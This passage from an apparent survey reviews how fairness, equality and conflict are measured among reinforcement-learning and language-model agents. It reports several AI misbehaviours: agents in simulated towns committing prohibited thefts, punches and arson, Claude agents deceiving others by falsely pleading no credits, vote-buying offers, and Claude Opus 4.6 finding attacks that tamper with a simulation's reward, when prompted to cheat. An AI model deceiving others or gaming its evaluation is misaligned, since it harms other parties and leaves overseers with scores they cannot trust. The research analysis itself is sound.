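In the Cleanup row, values of 0.25 and 0.75 gave similar mean returns, but returns varied almost five times as much at 0.75. The mean return at 0.5 was 470 points higher than at 0.75. If there were five runs at each value, the standard error of that difference would be about 240, so the lead would be only about two standard errors.

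SocialJax makes repeated runs practical. A billion steps of Coins take under three hours on a machine with one GPU, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for Melting Pot 2.0, depending on the training library. Ten runs would take under 30 hours instead of at least two months. The speed comes from running thousands of copies of a game in parallel. A single copy of Coins is slower than the original, at 2,000 steps per second compared with 12,000.

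SocialJax's standard results include only returns and one count per game, so researchers studying fairness need to add measures of equality and peace. They also need to use the suite's slower option, which gives each agent a separate network. The agents in the main training curves share one network, which rules out inequality caused by differences in learned skill.

### All the metrics for every run

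Ranking groups of agents by a single metric can put the wrong group first. Guo and colleagues measured cooperation in open Harvest by counting unpicked apples. Fully altruistic agents scored as more cooperative than agents with a common reward (38 apples left against 24), but they collected only 255 apples, against 420.

The next table shows three invented runs of Harvest. Each has four agents and lasts 1,000 steps, and a tag removes an agent for 25 steps.

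| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | 150, 120, 80, 50 | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 16, 15, 15, 14 |
| Total apples | **400** | 12 | 60 |
| Equality (E) | 0.79 | 0.54 | **0.98** |
| Tags | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Peace (maximum 4) | 3.2 | **4.0** | 3.8 |
| Sustainability | **495** | 480 | 60 |
| Apples left at the end | 90 | 140 | 0 |

Run B is the most peaceful because its agents did not compete for apples. They ate 12 and left 140, so they had no reason to remove one another. They may not have learned to harvest. Run C is the most equal because the resource collapsed. Its agents ate at step 60 on average and then had nothing left to divide.

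The table supports one firm conclusion about these runs, which is that an agent assigned a place at random would do best in run A. The poorest agent in run A collected 50 apples, more than the richest agent in either of the other two runs.

It doesn't show that run A is fair, since its richest agent collected three times as much as its poorest. It also doesn't show whether the tagging protected the apples or wasted time; testing that would require a run without the beam. And if each run used a different method, one run per method isn't enough to distinguish the methods' effects from chance.

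If all three runs used the same method, averaging them would be misleading. The averages (157 apples, an equality of 0.77 and a peace score of 3.7) suggest a moderately productive, fairly equal and mostly peaceful group, which none of the runs produced.

### Results by type of agent

Melting Pot 2.0 lets a designer give players different roles, each with its own observations and actions, but its main score averages over all the agents under test. Suppose the agents are split equally between two roles, and a method raises the return in one from 40 to 70 and lowers it in the other from 40 to 20. The average rises from 40 to 45, although half the agents have lost half their reward. A study should report each role's return with and without the method, and the hits that agents in each role gave and received.

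### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can become fair and peaceful only with each other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed a test for this:

1. Researchers train a "focal population" in a game, by any method and for as long as they like.
2. They freeze its policies and fill some of the places in the game with bots from a "background population" that the focal agents have never met.
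3. They score the average return of the focal agents alone.

The designers build the bots by rewarding them for chosen events and combining the learned behaviours with simple code. One bot in Cleanup, for example, cleans only when others do. The focal agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The 2021 version also fills every place with copies of one focal agent. This exposes groups that rely on a fixed division of labour, since five copies of an agent that only eats would starve in Cleanup.

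The raw scores in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* show the effect in open Harvest. A3C, OPRE and V-MPO are three learning algorithms.

| Learner | Training reward | With each other | With partners 1 | With partners 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Own | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C | Shared | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE | Own | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE | Shared | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
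| V-MPO | Own | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO | Shared | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random actions | – | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Agents with a shared reward collected three to four times as much as selfish agents among themselves, but they collected less with the second set of partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that such agents learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. Comparing learners within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because the partners change how much anyone can collect; even the random agents' score fell from 30.0 to 2.3.

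These scores come from one training run per learner and game, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. Agapiou and colleagues used three runs for Melting Pot 2.0.

Melting Pot's main score, the average return of the focal agents, would not reveal most inequality or conflict. Suppose two focal agents remove the only stranger and collect 100 apples each. They score 100, but they would have scored 67 if all three had shared the same 200 apples equally. The attack therefore raises the score, which would still be 100 if one focal agent had taken all 200 apples.

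*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes two focal agents in the 2023 contest that killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low returns. The winning team wrote its policies by hand. Its agents recognised each other in the territory game by turning and firing in a fixed pattern at the start, according to *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. The organisers concluded that several welfare metrics would have discouraged such strategies.

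Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest in *Beyond the high score*, estimating how well each entry coped with demands such as reciprocity. The top entries did especially well in tests without such demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough because some demands appeared in few tests and several always appeared together.

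The 2021 paper suggests measuring the background agents' average return and equality. In a version of Chicken, focal agents with a shared reward greatly raised the background agents' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent found a cooperator to exploit. This equality measure counts negative returns as zero, so it can't distinguish an agent that lost 50 points from one that earned nothing. It also leaves out inequality among the focal agents. The games record each zap, so researchers can also count attacks.

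A result "on Melting Pot" may not involve unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, uses four of the games with a shared reward and reports leaving out the test scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest's successor, which kept held-out tests but used language-model agents.

### A selfish newcomer

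Some of the contest's bots were designed to be selfish, including free riders in Cleanup, agents that always defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and aggressors in the territory game. The territory game also had a bot that did nothing, a useful control that lets researchers separate the harm a selfish agent does from the effect of losing a productive member.

A bot with a fixed script tests only one kind of selfishness. In a stricter test, researchers freeze the steered group and train a newcomer against it on its own reward, so that the newcomer can find whatever weakness pays best. Suppose four agents earned 50 each before a newcomer replaced one of them:

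| Newcomer | Each of the other three | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 35 | Selfishness pays, and the others bear the cost |
| 20 | 45 | The group resists exploitation at a small cost |
| 20 | 20 | Selfishness doesn't pay, but the group has lost most of its reward |

Morri and colleagues want an agent to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and induce a defector to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner doesn't cooperate. In Harvest, an agent that stops cooperating could deplete the apples, so the test should track sustainability as well as the newcomer's return.

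The number of newcomers matters too. In SocialJax's open Harvest, one defector was enough to do severe damage. The closed version has two rooms, and severe damage there took more than one defector, because a lone defector that has emptied one room still has to find the entrance to the other. A test with a single newcomer could therefore make the closed group look safer than it is.

Training with varied partners may help a population stay fair and peaceful. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models (networks that can use the history of an episode) against a diverse set of partners. The agents learned to adapt to a partner within an episode and to cooperate. Testing such agents requires partners that weren't used in training.

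### Changed resources

Melting Pot changes the partners but keeps the physical environment the same, so changes in resources need a separate test. In Harvest, researchers could run the frozen policies with apples regrowing at half, normal and double speed to see whether the agents' learned behavior still works. They could then let the agents continue learning at each speed to see whether the incentives still support that behavior.

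Comparing methods on different maps is a weaker test because it uses new agents for each map, but it can show how much a result depends on the layout. In Melting Pot's open Harvest, V-MPO agents with a shared reward collected 65.7 apples each, while selfish agents collected 16.3. In the closed version, where one agent can defend a room, selfish agents collected 99.4 and agents with a shared reward collected 26.1. This fits the idea that private territories help selfish agents preserve their apples.

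But in SocialJax's closed Harvest, agents with a common reward collected almost five times as much as selfish ones. The suites use different learners, observations and map layouts, so the cause is unclear. A claim about "Harvest" should at least name the version.

### The worst episodes

If 99.5% of episodes have a Jain's index of 0.98 and the rest have 0.60, the average is still 0.978, so the unfair episodes barely lower it. The simplest fix is to report the average of the worst 5% of episodes next to the overall average.

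Wang and Xie's FairTest searches for unfair episodes deliberately. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters promising candidates and keeps the best. Here a candidate is an episode of a trained group, and "best" means most likely to be unfair:

1. Run the group from random starting points to produce 7,500 episodes.
2. Keep the 1,500 that look most promising.
3. Create variants. Mutation returns to a random step, shifts the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the group play on from there. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where the agents' situations are similar.
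4. Select the most promising episodes and variants, and repeat for three generations.
5. Start again with new episodes, for three rounds in all.

Three scores guide the search. The first is Jain's index, and the second is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an episode is fair, based on its states and the agents' rewards. The third measures how undecided the agents were, because a small disturbance can easily change a close decision. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible actions, and a lower sum means more indecision. For example, two equally likely actions score 0.5, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.82.

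Wang and Xie compared FairTest with random testing and three other search methods, each with a stated budget of 18,000 episodes. They tested independent Q-learners (IQL) and QMIX, a method that trains the agents together on the team's reward. The table gives the average number of unfair episodes over ten test runs:

| Game and learner | Random | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
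| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 35 | 44 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 4,323 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 4,040 | 1,555 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit, IQL | 883 | 499 | 50 | 202 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 47 | 238 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in all six rows, on average 221% more than the best alternative. The failures it found also covered more of the possible states than those found by random testing, though GMT's covered more than FairTest's in three rows.

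However, the reported episode budgets are inconsistent. FairTest reports over 19,000 failures in foraging from 18,000 episodes, but its three starting pools alone contain 22,500 episodes. If the other methods had run twice as many episodes and found twice as many failures, FairTest would still have found more than twice as many as random testing in every row. In navigation, its lead over GMT would almost disappear for IQL, and GMT would be ahead for QMIX.

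Most of FairTest's advantage comes from choosing which candidates to keep. In pursuit with IQL, the search found 908 failures without guidance, 1,046 when guided by all three scores, and 4,523 when it also screened candidates by predicted fairness and indecision. The classifier's accuracy is less impressive than it looks because its inputs include the rewards used to calculate Jain's index.

FairTest shows what can go wrong and in which situations, but it deliberately searches for problems, so its counts don't show how often a group is unfair. Random testing gives a better estimate of that rate. Since mutation moves the agents, a designer should also check whether the group could reach the problem situations by itself.

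Neither IQL nor QMIX trains agents to be fair, so these results don't show how often fairness training fails. Researchers could measure this by running FairTest on groups with and without fairness training. Wang and Xie also suggest retraining agents on the failures FairTest finds. If agents are retrained this way, the final test should use a fresh search. Researchers could also look for violent episodes by replacing Jain's index with the number of steps that agents spend in time-outs and retraining the classifier to predict that number.

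## Equality and conflict among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that describes the situation to a large language model at every turn and carries out the action the model picks. The model is already trained, and its weights usually stay fixed while the agents interact. Their behaviour can still change as they build up memories and talk to each other, but no algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher reward. The outcome therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the memory and the rules.

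Researchers who study language-model agents without training them have no training curve to plot, so they compare models, prompts and rules, and repeat each run several times. Ten agents that share one model are also less independent than ten separate learners. Many of the simulated worlds have no numerical reward, so the analyst must decide which quantity to compare when measuring equality.

### Five simulated towns

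*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns simulated by the company Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources.

Agents could talk, vote, do research and write. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited these three actions. Their energy fell constantly, and recharging cost credits, which they could earn by winning votes for their achievements. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. The crime totals below come from a company post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest comes from the paper.

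| Town | Crimes | Survivors | Gini coefficient of credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | – |

The agents in the GPT-5-mini town neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all of them died within seven days. The town had almost as few crimes as the Claude town, but its agents could not commit crimes after they died, so crime counts should be reported with the number of survivors.

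Crime totals also make towns that die early look less violent than they were. The Gemini town had 683 crimes over 150 agent-days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok town lasted about four days, or at most 40 agent-days, so its rate was also at least 4.6. Its total was only about a quarter of the Gemini town's, but its agents were about as violent while they lived.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined the published logs and concluded that the deaths in the Grok town appeared to come from lack of energy, not from crime. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns may therefore have died out for the same reason, despite their very different crime totals.

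The paper counts successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes, though Gizmodo said the experiment didn't seem to define a crime. However, the paper's breakdown of the mixed town by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352. A close comparison of the towns would need a recount of the crimes from the released logs.

### Reading the towns' Gini coefficients

The Gini coefficients measure inequality in the credits that agents held at the end. Credits buy energy, so an agent that spends its income on staying alive looks poorer than one that saves it. The coefficients therefore reflect savings, while the usual equality metric uses returns.

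They also count only survivors, which understates how unequal the mixed town was. With three agents, the Gini coefficient is two thirds of the difference between the largest and smallest shares, so it can't exceed 0.67. The mixed town's 0.59 therefore means that its richest survivor held about 90% of the credits. On the stretched equality scale, where a monopoly scores 0, the Claude town scores 0.47, the Gemini town 0.43 and the mixed town 0.12. Counting the seven dead agents as owning nothing would raise the mixed town's Gini coefficient to 0.88.

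### Prompts and repeated runs

The fighting was emergent only in a weak sense, because the prompts partly invited it. They told every agent that violence was criminal, but also that punching or intimidating others would raise its influence, one of its four needs. The role description of the "conflict mediator" instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations.

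Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the released prompts and logs, using a later Grok model because the original had been retired. In two of their studies, the mediator committed 90% and 86% of all crimes. But the role doesn't fully explain which agents commit crimes. In Emergence AI's mixed town, the mediator ran on Gemini and committed only three of the 237 crimes in the breakdown, while two other Gemini agents committed 216. The rebuilt town counts intimidation as a crime and the original paper doesn't, so the original mediator's crime total may understate its hostility.

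Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run of each. They say the broad pattern was the same across runs but the numbers varied. (Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that Emergence AI ran each town only once, but Akkil and colleagues' paper contradicts this.) The variation can be large. In the rebuilt town, three runs without enforcement produced between 0 and 33 crimes and left between two and seven survivors. Without the spread for the original towns, a reader can't tell whether the difference between the Gini coefficients of 0.48 and 0.51 comes from the models or just from variation between runs.

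Akkil and colleagues present the towns as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. The agents ran on the developers' cheaper models, so the results don't rank the developers' best models.

### The same model in different company

The mixed town raises the question of whether a model behaves differently among other models. The table gives the percentage of actions that were crimes:

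| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues interpret these changes as "normative drift", in which agents adapt to the norms around them. The Grok agents' crime rate fell by a factor of ten, but a difference in roles could explain part of the drop. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one: scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. If agents in the other seven roles had committed most of the crimes in the Grok town, the rate would have fallen without any influence from other models. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would test this.

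The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad behaviour is even weaker. Their 0.04% crime rate comes from three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had saturated or that the agents had begun to restrain each other. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died. Plotting crimes per living agent would help distinguish these explanations.

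### Deception

Language lets agents harm each other in ways, such as deception, that a count of physical attacks leaves out. Akkil and colleagues looked for deception by having a language model search everything the agents said, planned or wrote in their diaries. They then checked the suspicious cases against the records of credits, votes and actions.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, at 18, compared with 12 in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. The 18 exclude 11 cases in which Claude agents were running declared experiments on deception. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none and would shut down unless they sent it one. This kind of fraud also affects equality, since it moves credits to agents that don't need them.

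The language model flagged 16 deceptions in the Gemini town. Checking the records confirmed five, showed that three were false alarms, and left the other eight unresolved. Across the towns, some of the false alarms were truthful reports of thefts or fires. The check can't find deceptions that the model missed, so the confirmed totals are minimums.

Offers and completed deals also need separate counts. Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two vote purchases, one of which the recipient later refunded, and no completed bribes.

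### How copying concentrates success

Agents can create large inequalities just by seeing what others have chosen. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every model had 17 separate worlds:

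- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw nothing about other agents' choices
- eight worlds of 720 agents with weak influence, where each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far
- eight worlds of 720 agents with strong influence, where the list also put the most recommended songs first

A song's share of the recommendations in the independent world indicates its appeal to that model. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the other worlds departed from these shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

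$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is song i's share with influence and $q_i$ is its share without. If two songs have equal appeal but one receives 80% of the recommendations, D is 0.19. At 90%, it is 0.37.

D doesn't measure inequality directly. If the split were 80–20 without influence and even with it, D would be 0.22, even though influence made the shares more equal. A study of inequality should therefore also report the Gini coefficient of the shares.

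Influence changed every model's recommendations. The average divergence was about nine times as large as among people when influence was weak, and about four times as large when it was strong. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which people downloaded songs, so the comparison is only rough.

Chance played a large part in which songs won. In all 13 models under strong influence, and in 12 under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did. Parallel worlds with the same model and songs therefore produced different winners. Averaging a song's share over the eight worlds would hide this, just as summing returns across training runs hides a monopoly that a different agent holds in each run.

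Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index were less prone to herding. Under strong influence, the results of three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people's.

The songs in this experiment became unequal, and the same process could also make agents unequal if they chose trading partners by popularity. An agent that happened to win the first few customers would keep attracting more, even if its rivals were just as good. A designer could hide the popularity counts, or at least list the options in random order. Random order alone reduced unpredictability in 12 of the 13 models, but unpredictability stayed well above its level in the independent worlds.

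### A Gini coefficient that depends on what it counts

Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied a public platform where 22 agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. Each step is a "node". The platform also gives every agent an activity score, which rises when others build on its nodes. Four agents show how different the two measures are:

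| Agent | Nodes | Activity score |
|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 33,952 | 20,141 |
| agentglm | 2,928 | 18,907 |
| qwenwork | 8 | 7,782 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 3,533 | 178 |

On one day in October 2026, the Gini coefficient was 0.58 for activity scores, which reflects how unequally agents attract follow-up work, and 0.745 for nodes, which reflects how unequally they produce it. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 22 agents, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.41 to 0.72 for activity scores and 0.57 to 0.84 for nodes.

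The top few agents can lose much of their share of the total score while a slightly larger group still holds nearly all of it. Within six days, the four most active agents' share fell from 97.2% to 49.4%, but the top ten still had at least 92%. Overall inequality also fell, from a Gini coefficient of at least 0.79, the minimum implied by a top-four share of 97.2% among 22 agents. The platform changed its taxes and rewards during those days, but Lei and Lei don't attribute the fall to either change.

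They also found that the announced rules did not reliably predict what agents earned. The platform had advertised a tenfold reward for continuing long chains of reasoning. In practice, a contribution earned the bonus only if it met four conditions and another agent then built on it. Of 354 contributions that met the four conditions, only 36 earned the bonus. Testing whether an incentive reduces inequality therefore requires checking the actual payments. The first author, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform, so the study had full access to its data but also a conflict of interest.

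### When agents bargain for people

If agents act for people, the inequality between those people matters most. Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real goods for 69 of the company's employees. The agents closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better outcomes, and those with weaker models didn't notice the difference.

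A satisfaction survey could therefore miss this kind of inequality, so a study has to compare what people gained, ideally after assigning the stronger and weaker models at random. Better instructions may not close the gap. In Project Swap, a more controlled sequel, the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

### Giving social metrics to a model that writes policies

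Social metrics can help to steer a group as well as to judge it. Gallego had language models write the program that controlled ten agents in Gathering or Cleanup:

1. The model writes a program, and all ten agents run it.
2. The researcher tests the program in several episodes.
3. The model receives its old program with the average reward per agent. In one version of the experiment, it also receives the efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace scores, with a short definition of each.
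4. The model revises the program, and the cycle repeats three times.

In both versions, the instruction was to maximise the average reward per agent. The table compares the results, with the version without social metrics first in each cell:

| Game and model | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 → 2.75 | 0.13 → 0.54 | 386 → 433 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 → 1.37 | −0.47 → 0.09 | 233 → 295 |
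| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 → 4.59 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 503 → 503 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 → 3.53 | 0.72 → 0.84 | 403 → 453 |

The social metrics helped most in Cleanup. Gallego attributes this to two opposite mistakes that can produce the same average reward there. If too few agents clean, pollution stops the apples from growing. If too many clean, they lose reward unnecessarily, because an agent loses a point for each cleaning action in this version. The average reward alone isn't enough for the model to identify its mistake, but the other metrics distinguish the two. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality because the cleaners lose points and the harvesters get the apples.

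The programs fit this explanation. When given the social metrics, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean when pollution rose, whereas the reward-only programs used a fixed number of cleaners. In Gathering, programs written with the metrics divided the map into territories and never attacked, while the reward-only programs included elaborate combat routines.

The evidence is limited because each setting had only three independent runs and the results overlapped. Gemini's efficiency in Cleanup ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with the metrics and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. The definitions alone might also have helped, since the model could infer from them that fairness and sustainability mattered. Giving the model the definitions without the scores would test this.

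The method also avoids the conflict of interest that makes these games dilemmas. One model controls all ten agents with the goal of raising their average reward, and letting one agent exploit the rest doesn't serve that goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if ten owners each had a model write a program for their own agent.

Good scores can also come from tampering. In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five attacks on the simulation that raised reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social metrics. The code that computes the scores should therefore run where the agents' programs can't alter it.

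### One agent for everyone, or one each

In four simulated settings with shared resources, *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

A shared agent can weigh one user's request against another's before acting, which separate agents can do only by negotiating. But whoever runs the shared agent also controls how it divides the resource. Before choosing a shared agent, a designer should check the outcome for each user, because a better total outcome could still leave some users worse off than with their own agents.

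### Enforcing the rules

Emergence AI's towns had laws and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared two forms of enforcement in their rebuilt town. One blocked prohibited actions before they took effect, and the other punished offenders afterwards.

Blocking eliminated completed offences as long as whoever ran the system applied the rules honestly. Some agents kept trying to offend, so a study should report attempts as well as completed offences. One town had no completed offences but still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

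Punishment worked less well. More reliable proof seemed to reduce offences among most agents, but the worst offender carried on and sometimes attacked those who had reported it. Unlike agents that learn from sanctions by adjusting their policies, these agents had fixed weights. The punished agent could read about its punishment, but it was still prompted to seek conflict. Rewriting that prompt would be an obvious next test.

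All three researchers had helped design the system that blocked prohibited actions, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. They used only Grok models, so punishment might work better on other models.
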